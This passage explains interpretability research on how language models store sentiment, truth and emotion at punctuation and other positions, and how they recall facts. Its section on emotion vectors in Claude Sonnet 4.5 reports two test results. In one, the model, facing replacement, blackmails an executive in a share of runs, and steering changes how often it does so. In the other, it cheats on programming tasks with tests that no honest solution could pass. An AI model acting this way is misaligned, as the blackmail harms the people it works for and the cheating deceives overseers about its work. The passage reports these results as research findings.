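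Head 12.17 takes part only in the middle step, where it is by far the most important head. Heads 14.4, 17.19, 20.10 and 22.5 can read what it writes at "Jack", but 12.2 can't because it is also in layer 12. Whatever 12.2 copies from "Jack" or "feels" to "very" must have reached those words before layer 12. The paper doesn't identify the heads that moved it there.

Some of the information bypasses both the comma and the name, because head 17.19 also attends to the periods at the end of the two preference sentences. The heads that read the comma also attend, though less, to the other words of the phrase, so they may copy some of the sentiment directly from "loves" to "Jack". To find out how much these heads depend on the comma, the researchers used path patching to change only the information that heads 12.2 and 12.17 copy from each position. The logit difference fell most when they changed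 the information copied from the comma. The published paper concludes that these heads rely "primarily" on the comma, whereas the same sentence in the preprint has "partially".

Tigges and colleagues only partly traced the step in the first row of the table. They looked into which components write to the comma but left a full answer for later research. Their experiments do show that the comma holds the preference and that later heads use it.

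The comma comes before "joins", so it can hold information only from "Jack loves parties" and from Carl's sentence. Nothing up to that point indicates which person the last sentence will be about, so the model has to store the preference before anything shows that it will be needed. The second "Jack" then holds a preference that comes entirely from this story, whereas in factual recall the model fills in the last subject position with what it learned about the subject in training.

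The heads that matter for punctuation partly differ from those that matter for the words themselves. Some had a large effect when the researchers patched the phrases, others when they patched the commas, and one had a strong effect in both cases. Tigges and colleagues suggest that the model may have developed a specific ability to read summaries, because if the heads simply attended to any token with strong sentiment, one would expect the same heads to matter in both cases.

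### Three swaps with fixed attention weights

The heads reveal a route for information through the comma. To measure how much of the information takes this route, the researchers swapped value vectors between a story and its mirror image. A head's value vector at a position is the information the head copies from that position. After a swap at the comma, heads that attend to it receive "Jack hates parties", although the text still reads "Jack loves parties".

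The researchers froze the attention weights, so every head kept its weights from the original run. Suppose a head at the second "Jack" puts a weight of 0.5 on the comma and 0.2 on "loves", and the sentiment at both is +1 (the figures are invented). Its output is 0.7. If the researchers swap the comma's value to −1, the output becomes −0.5 + 0.2 = −0.3, a drop of 1.0. Without frozen weights, the swap might also shift the head's attention, say to 0.1 on the comma and 0.6 on "loves". The output would then be −0.1 + 0.6 = 0.5, a drop of only 0.2, and the comma would look unimportant even though the head normally relies on it.

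They made three swaps in Pythia-2.8b:

| Value vectors from the mirror image | Value vectors held at their original values | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Phrases before the commas | Commas and periods | −38% |
| Commas and periods | None | −37% |
| All | None | −75% |

The first swap works only because the researchers held the punctuation fixed. The comma gets its information from the phrase before it, so changing the phrase would otherwise change the comma too, and the result would combine the phrase's direct effect with its effect through the comma.

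The preprint describes the second swap as patching only the two commas, while the published paper lists two commas and two periods. Both report −37%, so the published version probably corrects the description of the same experiment. The difference matters because the periods, unlike the commas, come after "joins" and "avoids" and can hold information from those words.

The scale of these percentages is unclear. For the directional patching results on film reviews, the paper's glossary defines 100% as a full reversal. The tables for the mood stories give only a "change in logit difference". They may instead use a plain percentage, where −100% brings the logit difference to zero and −200% reverses it.

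The plain percentage seems more likely, because one model in the replication reaches −181%. On the glossary's scale, swapping in values from the mirror image would make that model favour the opposite answer about 2.6 times as strongly as it had favoured the original. On the plain scale, the figure would be 81% as strongly, which is natural for a swap that leaves part of the computation unchanged.

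If the −75% for Pythia-2.8b is a simple percentage change, a quarter of the original logit difference remains, so the original answer still has the higher logit on average even when all the value vectors come from the mirror-image story. A complete swap would give about −200%, since the two versions of a story should have opposite logit differences of similar size. Much of the difference between the stories must then depend on the attention weights, which the experiment keeps fixed. For example, a head might attend to whichever name goes with "loves". In the mirror-image story it would attend to the other name, but the fixed weights keep it on the original one.

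Tigges and colleagues conclude that half the effect of the phrases on the answer passes through summary positions. For Pythia-2.8b, the figures are 38 and 37, and 37 is 49% of their total of 75. But if the plain scale is right, that total covers only the effect that passes through the value vectors with fixed attention weights, which is only part of what the model does with the phrases.

### The same swaps in seven models

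The researchers repeated the three swaps in six other models. The first three columns of figures in the table are theirs, and the other three are calculated from them. The shares are the same on either scale because each is a ratio of two percentages on the same scale.

| Model | All values | Phrases alone | Punctuation alone | Unexplained by the two parts | Punctuation's share, changed alone | Punctuation's share, changed after the phrases |
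|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8b | −75% | −38% | −37% | 0 | 49% | 49% |
| Pythia-6.9b | −152% | −46% | −68% | 38 | 45% | 70% |
| Mistral-7b | −155% | −16% | −100% | 39 | 65% | 90% |
| Gemma-2b | −152% | −68% | −42% | 42 | 28% | 55% |
| Gemma-7b | −120% | −42% | −52% | 26 | 43% | 65% |
| Qwen-1.8b | −181% | −71% | −72% | 38 | 40% | 61% |
| Qwen-7b | −145% | −32% | −36% | 77 | 25% | 78% |

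In every model, swapping the punctuation alone lowers the logit difference by at least 36%. In Mistral-7b the drop is 100%, compared with only 16% when the phrases alone are swapped. Pythia-2.8b is therefore not the only model that stores sentiment at punctuation. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) also found that models differ in how they use periods and question marks. In later layers of GPT-2, these tokens were both necessary and sufficient for answering, but in Gemma they were never both.

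Outside Pythia-2.8b, however, the separate effects of the phrases and the punctuation don't add up to the full effect. In Qwen-7b, swapping only the phrases gives 32 points and swapping only the punctuation gives 36, but swapping everything gives 145, so more than half of the full effect appears only when the researchers change both.

One possible reason is that the effects of changing the phrases and the punctuation interact. If only the phrases change, the punctuation still supports the original answer, and later layers may produce that answer as long as some evidence for it remains. Changing both removes all the evidence for it.

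The other possible reason is that the two parts leave out some of the words. The researchers describe the first swap as covering the phrases before the commas, such as "Jack loves parties". If so, neither part includes "and joins them whenever possible", although "joins" also indicates that Jack likes parties. Swapping all the values does include those words. The published results don't distinguish between these two explanations.

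Because of the unexplained part, punctuation's share of the effect depends on what else the researchers have changed. If they change only the punctuation in Qwen-7b, it accounts for 36 of 145 points, or 25%. If they have already changed the phrases, changing everything else moves the logit difference from −32% to −145%, which is another 113 points, or 78% of the whole. The same kind of interaction makes noising and denoising give different results. The 78% may also be too high for punctuation, since it includes any effect of words like "joins".

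"Half" is a precise result only for Pythia-2.8b. In five of the other six models, 50% lies between the two shares, and in Mistral-7b both shares are above 50%. A substantial part of the effect passes through punctuation in all seven models, but for most of them the data don't determine how much.

Tigges and colleagues also describe summarization as a feature of larger models with longer contexts. The replication includes two sizes each of Pythia, Gemma and Qwen. When the researchers change only the punctuation, its share rises with size in Gemma but falls in Pythia and Qwen. When they change the phrases first, punctuation's share rises with size in all three families. Whether larger models rely more on punctuation therefore depends on how one assigns the unexplained part, and three pairs of models are a small sample.

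The replication covers only the swaps. The researchers named the heads only for Pythia-2.8b, so the same storage at commas might depend on a different arrangement of heads in Mistral or Qwen.

### Does distance matter?

The researchers also tested whether Pythia-2.8b relies more on punctuation when the preference is further from the question. They used simpler stories, in which John loves parties and Mark hates them. Each preference is a complete sentence ending in a period, and they inserted irrelevant text after it, such as a detail about the red hat John wears while cycling. They then compared the effect of swapping the values at these periods with the effect of swapping the values at the words before them.

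The first two columns of the table show their results. The third converts the ratio into the periods' share of the two effects combined.

| Inserted tokens after each preference | Effect of periods divided by effect of phrases | Periods' share of the combined effects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 | 22% |
| 10 | 0.63 | 39% |
| 18 | 0.92 | 48% |
| 22 | 1.15 | 53% |

The periods have less than a third of the effect of the phrases when no text is inserted, but 15% more effect than the phrases when 22 tokens are inserted. Tigges and colleagues call this a first step and suggest that summaries may become more important as models handle longer texts.

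The ratio could rise without the periods becoming more important. In an invented example, the effect of the phrases falls from 40 to 10 while that of the periods stays at 11.5, so the ratio rises from 0.29 to 1.15, as in the table. The model would then have lost access to the phrases over distance without storing any more at the periods. The published ratios are equally consistent with this explanation and with the one in which the periods take over from the phrases.

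The model could also store the preference in the inserted text. In the sentence about John's hat, it could store information about John at the opening "He", which refers to him, or at the final punctuation. Comparing only the original periods and phrases would miss this. The longest insertion is only about a sentence long, so the test gives little basis for predictions about texts of several pages.

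The share of the effect that passes through punctuation, claimed to be half, depends heavily on how the story is worded, even within Pythia-2.8b. The ratio of the effect at punctuation to the effect at phrases was 0.97 (37 to 38) in the original stories but 0.29 in the shortest ones, with the same preferences. The original stories have two punctuation marks for each person instead of one, and more words between the first mark and the question.

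### Removing sentiment at the commas in real reviews

In the mood stories, the commas always come right after a preference. To test text not written for the experiment, the researchers returned to the film reviews in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, again adding "Review Sentiment:" after each one. They kept only reviews that contained at least one comma and that Pythia-2.8b classified correctly, with both the positive and negative labels among its ten most likely next tokens.

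They then ablated the residual stream in every layer, using averages instead of zeros. One version did this only along the DAS sentiment direction. Another replaced the whole vector at each comma with that layer's average comma vector.

| Removed | At which tokens | Change in logit difference | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment direction | All | −71% | 62% |
| Random directions | All | Less than 1% | Over 99% |
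| Sentiment direction | Commas | −18% | 82% |
| Whole vector | Commas | −17% | 81% |

The preprint's abstract reports the same results as percentages of above-chance accuracy. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so the model starts 50 points above chance. Removing the sentiment direction at all tokens lowers accuracy by 38 points, or 76% of that margin. Removing it only at the commas lowers accuracy by 18 points, or 36% of the margin. Since 18 is 47% of 38, the preprint describes the loss at the commas as nearly half of the total.

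Measured by the logit difference, though, the loss at the commas is only a quarter of the total (18 out of 71). The two measures differ because accuracy changes only when the model's preference switches from one label to the other. Some reviews probably start with a small logit difference, so a small change is enough to make the model misclassify them, and a larger change doesn't reduce accuracy on those reviews any further. Losing the first 18% of the logit difference lowers accuracy by 18 points, and losing the next 53% lowers it by only another 20. "Nearly half" is correct for accuracy, but the commas play a smaller role when measured by the logit difference, which the researchers prefer in many tests because it is more sensitive.

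The last two rows of the table link the commas to the sentiment direction more directly than the mood stories do. Swapping value vectors transfers everything a head copies from the comma, so it doesn't show which direction the stored preference lies along. In the reviews, removing the whole comma vector lowers accuracy by 19 points, only one more than removing the sentiment direction alone. Nearly all the information at the commas that matters for this classification therefore seems to lie along that direction. At the sentiment words in GPT-2 small, nearly four in ten verdicts flipped only when the researchers patched everything rather than that direction alone. The models and tasks differ, but we would expect this difference if commas hold a condensed version of the sentiment and the words themselves hold more.

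### What the selection and the method leave open

The choice of reviews affects how far these figures generalise. The researchers kept only reviews that the model classified correctly, so accuracy starts at 100% and any sufficiently strong disturbance would lower it. The test with random directions reduces this problem, but it is a weaker control for replacing the whole vector at the commas, which removes far more than one direction.

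The figures also apply only to reviews with commas. Commas must matter less across all the reviews that the model classifies correctly, because some have none. However, Tigges and colleagues included every comma, whatever its role in the sentence. Many commas in ordinary text don't end a phrase that expresses an opinion, so the researchers consider the size of the effect more significant.

Ablation in every layer keeps later layers from restoring the sentiment, so it tests whether the model needs sentiment at the commas at any stage. It doesn't show which layer the sentiment arrives in, or which heads write or read it. The attention weights can also change, unlike in the mood-story swaps, so some of the loss could arise because heads attend to an altered comma more or less than to a normal one.

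The size of the loss can also understate how much sentiment the commas normally contribute, because the model can use the adjective before a comma instead if it carries the same sentiment. A complementary test would remove the sentiment direction everywhere except at the commas and the final tokens, and check how many reviews the model still classifies correctly.

Removing the direction at all tokens also removes it at "Review Sentiment:", where the model forms its answer. Any sentiment that travels from a comma to the answer has to pass through that last position. The 38 points therefore include the loss of sentiment from every source, and the remaining 20 could involve periods, nouns or the final tokens as much as adjectives. This means the comparison with all tokens doesn't show that half the reviews depend on commas and half on words.

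The published ablations also don't compare commas with other neutral tokens. The researchers could have removed the sentiment direction at an equal number of words such as "the" and "of", which have no more sentiment than a comma. A much smaller effect there would mean that commas have a special role in storing sentiment. A similar effect would mean that the model spreads sentiment over whatever tokens follow the opinion, with no special role for commas.

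## Later tests: truth, emotion and punctuation in other models

If language models generally store information at summary positions, the pattern should also appear for concepts other than sentiment and in newer models. Since 2023, researchers have looked for it with the truth of factual statements, simple logical rules and emotions.

### Truth at the end of a statement

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied LLaMA-2, a family of Meta models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Their prompt gives two statements labeled true or false, then ends with "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". Replacing "Chicago" with "Toronto" makes the last statement true. They patched the residual stream from the true version into the false one, one position and layer at a time, and measured how far the model's preference moved from "FALSE" to "TRUE".

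In the 13B model, three groups of activations mattered: those at the name of the city, those at "Canada" and the period after it, and those at the end of the prompt, where the vectors already held the answer.

The third group resembles the sentiment result, although the task partly determines where it lies. The statement has no truth value until "Canada" appears, so no earlier position could store one. The information at the period is stronger evidence of the resemblance, because later heads could have read the truth value from "Canada" instead. Truth also seems to be less mixed with the identity of the last word at the period. When Marks and Tegmark took vectors from the last word, the largest differences sometimes reflected the word itself, so that statements ending in "China" formed a cluster whether true or false. At the period, true and false statements separated even without the labelled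 examples and the request for a verdict. As with the preferences in the mood stories, the model stores the information before anything in the text shows that it will be needed.

The 7B and 13B models both showed this pattern. The 70B model showed it for statements about cities but not for statements such as "The Spanish word 'carne' means 'meat'".

Marks and Tegmark then fitted truth directions to the activations and used them to steer the model. They added a direction at the end of false statements, or subtracted it at the end of true ones, and checked whether the model judged the statement true or false. In the table, 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model gave the opposite verdict as confidently as it does when that verdict is correct. They tested only on Spanish translations, which they had not used to fit any of the directions.

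| Fitted to | Method | 13B: false to true | 13B: true to false | 70B: false to true | 70B: true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Mean difference | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and their negations | Mean difference | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
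| "x is larger than y" | Mean difference | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Mean difference | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

A direction fitted to comparisons of numbers changes whether the model labels statements about Spanish vocabulary true or false, so the model must use something the two topics share. In the 13B model, the direction found by mean difference has a far larger effect than the one found by logistic regression, although the two classify the statements about equally well.

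The last row makes it less certain that this shared feature is truth, and Marks and Tegmark leave the question open. That row's direction comes from text that makes no factual claims and ends in either a likely or an unlikely word. It classifies truth poorly on many datasets, yet in the 13B model it moves false statements almost as far towards "TRUE" as the direction fitted to cities does. For the translations, truth and likelihood have a correlation of 0.95, which may explain part of the effect.

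In the 70B model, patching did not locate the truth of translations at the end of the statement, but steering there still changed the model's verdicts. Later layers can evidently respond to a truth signal at that position even if the model doesn't normally rely on one there. Successful steering at a period therefore doesn't show that the model stores anything at it.

Negation is also similar to the sentiment case. In early layers of the 13B model, the direction from false to true city statements is opposite for plain and negated statements. The two directions become perpendicular in later layers and finally align. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the early layers represent something like how closely a city and a country are associated, which correlates with truth in plain statements and with falsehood in negated ones.

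These studies read truth directions and steered with them, but did not trace the components that write them. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) built a one-layer transformer to show how such a direction could arise. In its training data, true statements tend to appear together, so telling true from false helps to predict what comes next. The network memorised individual facts within a few training steps and learned to separate true from false statements much later. The grouping of true statements could explain why a model keeps a statement's truth available to the text that follows, though a one-layer model can't show which heads do so in LLaMA-2.

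### Zeroing and swapping punctuation in three models

*Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* tests punctuation with short logic problems, such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to answer "True", "False" or "Unknown". After training, the models got 93% to 96% of the answers right.

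In one set of experiments, the researchers set the residual stream to zero after a given layer, either at the punctuation only or everywhere else. They call punctuation necessary if accuracy collapses in the first case and sufficient if it is preserved in the second. Periods and question marks together were both necessary and sufficient in five of GPT-2's 12 layers, in one of DeepSeek's 24 and in none of Gemma's. In Gemma's layers 12, 15 and 17 they were sufficient but not necessary.

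The GPT-2 result is weaker evidence of storage than it seems. In layers 7 to 11, the question mark alone was enough, but it is also the last token in the example prompts. The model presumably forms its answer there, so that token's vector would have to contain the answer by the late layers, whether or not the model uses summary positions.

The results for periods alone are harder to interpret. After layer 7, the experiment erased everything except the periods, and GPT-2 kept its accuracy. But if the question comes last, as in the examples, this erases the question, and the periods before it can't hold any information about what it asks. Either many answers can be guessed without the question, or the full prompts are laid out differently.

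Zeroing can also lower accuracy in ways other than removing information. In layer 4, GPT-2 answered well when the researchers kept only the question mark. It answered badly when they kept the question mark and all the words but removed the periods, and its accuracy fell gradually as they kept more words. The question mark held enough information in both cases, so the extra words must have interfered with it, an effect the researchers call dilution.

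A second experiment is a better test of storage because it swaps activations instead of deleting them. The researchers copied the vector at the first period in one prompt, which followed "Ben is purple", to the first period in another, which followed "Dave is nice". They then asked "Is Ben purple?" and counted how often the answer followed the swapped-in sentence. In DeepSeek, this happened in just over 20% of cases in the earliest layers, about 60% at layer 4 and 20% afterwards. The effect also peaked at layer 4 in GPT-2, but the swap had little effect at any layer in Gemma.

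By contrast, swapping the first sentence's words but not its period worked well in early layers and then lost most of its effect. In GPT-2 and DeepSeek, this drop came at about the layer where the period began to matter. This would be expected if attention heads copy the sentence's content to the period in the first few layers, but the experiment doesn't identify those heads or look for a direction.

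The researchers suggest that Gemma differs because it has a longer context window (the amount of text a model can process at once) or because its developers trained it to imitate a larger model. The first explanation doesn't fit their own figures, which list a window of 16,000 tokens for DeepSeek and 8,000 for Gemma. They also retrained all of GPT-2's weights but trained only a small set of added weights for the other two models, so some of GPT-2's reliance on punctuation could come from the fine-tuning. The task seems to matter as much as the model family, since swapping only the punctuation in the mood stories clearly affected a Gemma model of similar size.

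### Is punctuation special among neutral words?

The ablations of sentiment at commas did not include a comparison with words like "the" and "of". In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) compare tokens in a different way. They combined a token's vectors from all layers and trained a copy of the model to reconstruct the preceding text from the result. A better reconstruction indicates that the token's vectors contain more information about its context.

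In models from the OPT, Phi and Llama families, the context could be reconstructed best from the vectors at determiners (words such as "the" and "a") and punctuation. Reconstruction also worked well from prepositions, but nouns gave some of the worst results. This suggests that models keep information about the context at many kinds of neutral tokens, perhaps because these tokens have little meaning of their own. The result shows that this information can be read from the vectors, but not that the model uses it.

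Razzhigaev and colleagues also deleted words and punctuation from the input. They tested four models on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and on BABILong, which scatters a few relevant facts through about 4,000 tokens of unrelated text.

| Model | MMLU, original | MMLU, no punctuation | BABILong, original | BABILong, no punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.8% | 39.1% | 42.0% | 37.7% |
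| Mistral-7B | 42.3% | 41.1% | 37.3% | 32.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 43.0% | 41.9% | 38.8% | 35.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 36.2% | 34.8% | 36.6% | 33.3% |

Accuracy falls by about one point on the exam questions and by three to five points on the long texts. This fits the idea that punctuation matters more over long distances. But deleting a period also removes a sentence boundary and produces a kind of text the model rarely saw in training. The experiment can't separate these effects from the loss of a storage position.

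One comparison counts against the storage explanation. In another condition, GPT-4o deleted only the punctuation and common function words it classified as safe to remove. On BABILong, this reduced the performance of Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B slightly more than deleting all such tokens did. If the harm came mainly from losing storage positions, deleting fewer of them should have done less damage.

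### Emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The most recent of these studies, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), examined a far more capable model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is a chat model from the researchers' own company, Anthropic. The researchers had the model write 1,200 stories for each of 171 emotions, about characters who feel that emotion. For each emotion, they averaged the residual stream over its stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. They also removed the main directions along which activations vary in emotionally neutral texts.

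The 171 vectors vary most along an axis that corresponds to valence. This axis explains 26% of their variance and has a correlation of 0.81 with human ratings. A second axis, which corresponds to arousal, explains 15% and has a correlation of 0.66. A single sentiment direction would capture only the first axis.

The vectors are active at several positions that resemble the summary positions in Pythia. Sofroniew and colleagues compared the punctuation at the end of a user's message with the colon that opens the assistant's turn. Across eight messages in which the user's mood differed from the likely tone of the reply, the emotions at the two positions were almost unrelated (correlation 0.11). The emotions at the colon correlated with those in the reply at 0.87, compared with 0.59 for those at the user's punctuation. But the model also predicts the first word of its reply at the colon, so the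 colon is more like "very" in the mood stories than like the comma.

A closer parallel comes from 16 short texts in which two people feel different emotions. When a later sentence refers back to one of them, for instance as "her", that person's emotion is weak at the pronoun in early layers and stronger in later ones, while the other person's stays low. This closely resembles how the second "Jack" acquires Jack's feelings about parties, but in a much larger model and with many emotions instead of one scale. However, the evidence consists of projections, which don't show which heads moved the emotion to the pronoun or whether those heads took it from punctuation.

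The researchers also searched for a vector that tracks a character's emotion at every token, even when the emotion isn't relevant. Their classifier did well on its own test set, but on ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content, so they think it overfitted. They suggest that the model may leave a character's emotion in the vectors at earlier positions, where attention heads can retrieve it when needed. One way to do this would be to store the emotion at summary positions.

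Negation works somewhat differently from the GPT-2 examples. In early layers, an emotion word has a similar projection whether the text says someone feels the emotion or doesn't. By the late layers, the projection has dropped to nearly zero in the negated text. In GPT-2 small, the projection became negative, but the sentiment direction has an opposite end, whereas "not nervous" doesn't specify another emotion.

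Steering with the vectors changed the model's actions as well as its tone. In one test, the model acts as a company's assistant and reads emails showing that a new system will replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector, at 5% of the typical length of the residual stream, raised this to 72%, while adding the "calm" vector reduced it to zero. Adding either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common, so the effect doesn't depend on valence alone.

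In programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, the model cheated in about 5% of runs when the researchers subtracted the "desperate" vector and in about 70% when they added it, both at 10% of the typical length. These experiments show that the vectors affect behaviour, but not whether the model stores an emotion at particular positions, because the researchers steered throughout the text.

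### Which components write the emotion?

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, looked for the components involved in inferring emotion in ten models from five families. They used descriptions of real events whose writers had reported their own emotions. Each model had to name the writer's emotion as the next token, choosing from 13 emotions, and the researchers kept only the descriptions for which the model's answer matched the writer's.

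In Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, linear classifiers could read the emotion at the last token almost as well from layer 10 as from any later layer. The researchers then patched the last token, replacing its activations with those from a description with a different emotion. Patching attention outputs changed the answer only around layers 9 to 11, and patching MLP outputs changed it in slightly later layers. All ten models had a similar band of layers near the middle. These locations are approximate because each patch covered five neighbouring layers.

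Attention heads in the middle layers probably bring emotional information to the last token, and MLP layers probably then process it. Layer 9 is also the first in which the last token attends strongly to emotionally important words. This suggests the heads take information directly from those words, as some heads in GPT-2 small do, and not only through punctuation. But attention weights alone don't show how much a head copies from a position. Tak and colleagues patched only the last token, so their experiments would miss any information stored at intermediate tokens.

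They also fitted directions to the writers' evaluations of the events, such as how pleasant an event was or whether someone else had caused it. Steering along these directions at layer 9 had mostly intuitive effects. Steering toward pleasantness produced more answers of "joy" and "pride", and steering toward other people's responsibility produced more "anger". Steering had no effect in later layers and gave implausible results in earlier ones. The study located the layers that matter but did not trace individual heads or neurons.

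Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, traced the emotion that Llama-3.2-3B expresses, rather than the emotion it infers from a text. They instructed the model to reply to 480 everyday situations in anger, sadness, happiness, fear, surprise or disgust, and fitted a direction for each emotion at the last token before the reply. The directions were already perfectly distinguishable in the first layer, though there they may largely reflect the word "anger" or "fear" in the instruction.

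Wang and colleagues used direct attribution to find the neurons that write a direction. For attention heads, they set one head at a time to zero and measured how much the projection onto the direction fell. On new situations, removing the top two to four neurons in each layer caused most of the drop in projection, and removing up to 128 lowered it only a little more. A few heads per layer also accounted for most of the heads' effect. Removing random neurons or heads changed almost nothing.

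The ablations show only that these components matter for the projection, because the researchers used the projection both to select the components and to measure the effect of removing them. The researchers conclude that the components are necessary for emotional expression, but they did not report whether replies became less angry without them.

They did test the replies in the opposite experiment. For each emotion, they chose a set of neurons and heads across all layers, averaging ten per attention or MLP layer, or about 560 in total. Without any instruction to express an emotion, they added to each of these components the difference that the emotion typically makes to it. GPT-4o-mini judged that 99.65% of the replies had the intended emotion, compared with 91.22% when they instead added the directions to the residual stream. For surprise, the figures were 100% and 67.71%.

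Wang and colleagues call each set an emotion circuit. The sets for different emotions share few neurons (an average overlap of 0.056) but many attention heads (0.454), which suggests that emotions use common heads and more specialised neurons. The researchers did not use path patching to test which components feed into which others. Their result shows that these components together can produce an emotion, but it does not trace a route from one word to another, as the nine-head circuit in GPT-2 small does.

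The method worked only partly in Qwen2.5-7B, where adding the directions succeeded in over 92% of cases for happiness and surprise but under 5% for the four negative emotions. The researchers attribute the failures to safety training. But Claude also had safety training, and steering it towards desperation and anger had strong effects, so safety training does not always block such steering. The directions or the steering strength may have suited Qwen less well.

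### What this does to the claim about commas

The 2023 claim now has support beyond sentiment and beyond a single set of stories. LLaMA-2 stores something closely related to truth at the end of a statement, and intervening at the punctuation there changes its output. In DeepSeek, swapping a period can change which sentence determines the answer.

There is less support for the stronger claim that summaries become more important in larger models. The largest LLaMA-2 model used the end of the statement for one kind of fact but not the other, while the two smaller ones used it more consistently. In the logic problems, the smallest model relied on punctuation the most. These comparisons involve few models and tasks, but they show no steady increase with size.

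Punctuation also looks less likely to have a special role. Determiners hold about as much recoverable context as punctuation, and Claude's emotion vectors become active at pronouns. A summary position may be any token with little content of its own that comes after the information and before the model uses it.

The evidence for emotion is weaker because none of the experiments swapped or removed activations at punctuation in the middle of a text. The two studies that located components worked at the last token, where the model forms its answer or begins its reply. They therefore can't show how the information gets from the phrase to the comma, which Tigges and colleagues left unexplained.

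## Factual recall in three steps: enrichment, relation, extraction

Unlike the mood stories, a factual prompt such as "Beats Music is owned by" doesn't contain its answer. GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model (48 layers, 1.5 billion parameters), continues it with "Apple", so some of its components must supply a fact learned in training.

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues looked for these components by scrambling the subject's name and testing which activations could restore the answer. Their results left open what the model stores at the name and how it picks out the one fact needed to complete the prompt. Geva and colleagues studied both questions a year later.

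### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues used 1,000 prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. Their running example is "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model continues with "Seattle". They ran the model on each prompt in three ways. In the clean run, they saved every activation. In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, with a standard deviation three times that of ordinary token embeddings, which removed much of the model's information about which subject the prompt names. In the third run, they added the noise again but restored the activation at one position and layer to its clean value.

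They call this method causal tracing. It is a form of denoising that uses noise instead of a second prompt, and it measures two differences in the probability P of the correct answer:

total effect = P(clean run) − P(corrupted run)

indirect effect = P(restored run) − P(corrupted run)

The noise lowered the average probability of the answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a single layer 15 vector at the last subject position recovered 8.7 points on average, nearly half of the loss. An appendix gives the restored probability as 15.0%, which would be a gain of only 6.5 points, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

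The new finding was the strong effect of restoring vectors in the middle layers at the end of the name, several words before the prediction. Restoring vectors at the last position of the prompt also had a large effect in the final layers, as expected, since the model makes its prediction there.

The researchers then restored only the MLP outputs or only the attention outputs. Restoring the output of one layer did almost nothing, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject position, restoring the MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, with the peak around layer 17, while restoring the attention outputs recovered only 1.6. At the last position of the prompt, attention mattered more.

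In a further test, they restored the clean vector at the last subject position but held the MLP output of every later layer there at its corrupted value. Restoring the vector in the lowest layers now had little effect, while restoring it in higher layers worked almost as well as before. A clean vector in an early layer therefore helps only if later MLP layers can process it, and by the higher layers most of this processing is complete. Holding the attention outputs at their corrupted values had no similar effect.

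From these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle MLP layers receive a vector that identifies the subject and add properties the model has memorised about it. Attention heads in high layers then copy the accumulated information to the last position. They also conjectured that any middle MLP layer could hold any fact. They developed a method for changing a fact by rewriting the weights of a single MLP layer, and it worked best with the middle layers and the last subject position. Later researchers disputed that causal tracing identifies the best layers to edit.

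Some prompts don't follow the average pattern. In a prompt about who developed Windows Media Player, the decisive MLP outputs are at "Windows", and the answer for the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric doesn't depend on "Electric". In both cases, the first word of the name is enough to determine the answer. Traces of two larger models, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, looked similar to those of GPT-2 XL, but attention in the first layers seemed to matter more at the last subject position.

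### Blocking attention to the subject and the relation

Causal tracing shows which vectors are enough to restore an answer. Geva and colleagues wanted to know when the information in those vectors reaches the last position. They took prompts from CounterFact, Meng and colleagues' collection of facts, and kept those that each model completed correctly. This left 1,209 prompts for GPT-2 XL and 1,199 for GPT-J, EleutherAI's 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters. The correct answer is a single token, so it may be only the start of a word, such as "Wash" for "Washington".

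Their method, attention knockout, uses a part of the model that is already there. A head computes its table of attention weights as

A = softmax(Q Kᵀ / √(d/H) + M)

where Q and K contain the query and key vectors, d is the length of the residual stream vector and H the number of heads in a layer. M is a mask. It is normally 0 for the current and earlier positions and −∞ for later ones, which prevents a head from looking ahead. To block position r from attending to position c in a chosen layer, the researchers also set

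M(r, c) = −∞ for every head in that layer

The exponential of −∞ is zero, so the head puts no weight on c. The softmax scales up the other weights so that they still sum to one. In an invented example, a head at "by" puts a weight of 0.5 on "Music", 0.3 on "owned" and 0.2 on "by" itself. Blocking "Music" changes the weights to 0.6 on "owned" and 0.4 on "by".

Geva and colleagues blocked the last position from attending to either the subject or the other words, which express the relation (for example, "is owned by"). They did this in nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. Blocking the subject lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%, with the largest drops in the middle and upper layers. Blocking the relation lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the largest drops in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore reaches the last position in earlier layers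 than information about the subject, whether the subject comes first in the prompt or later.

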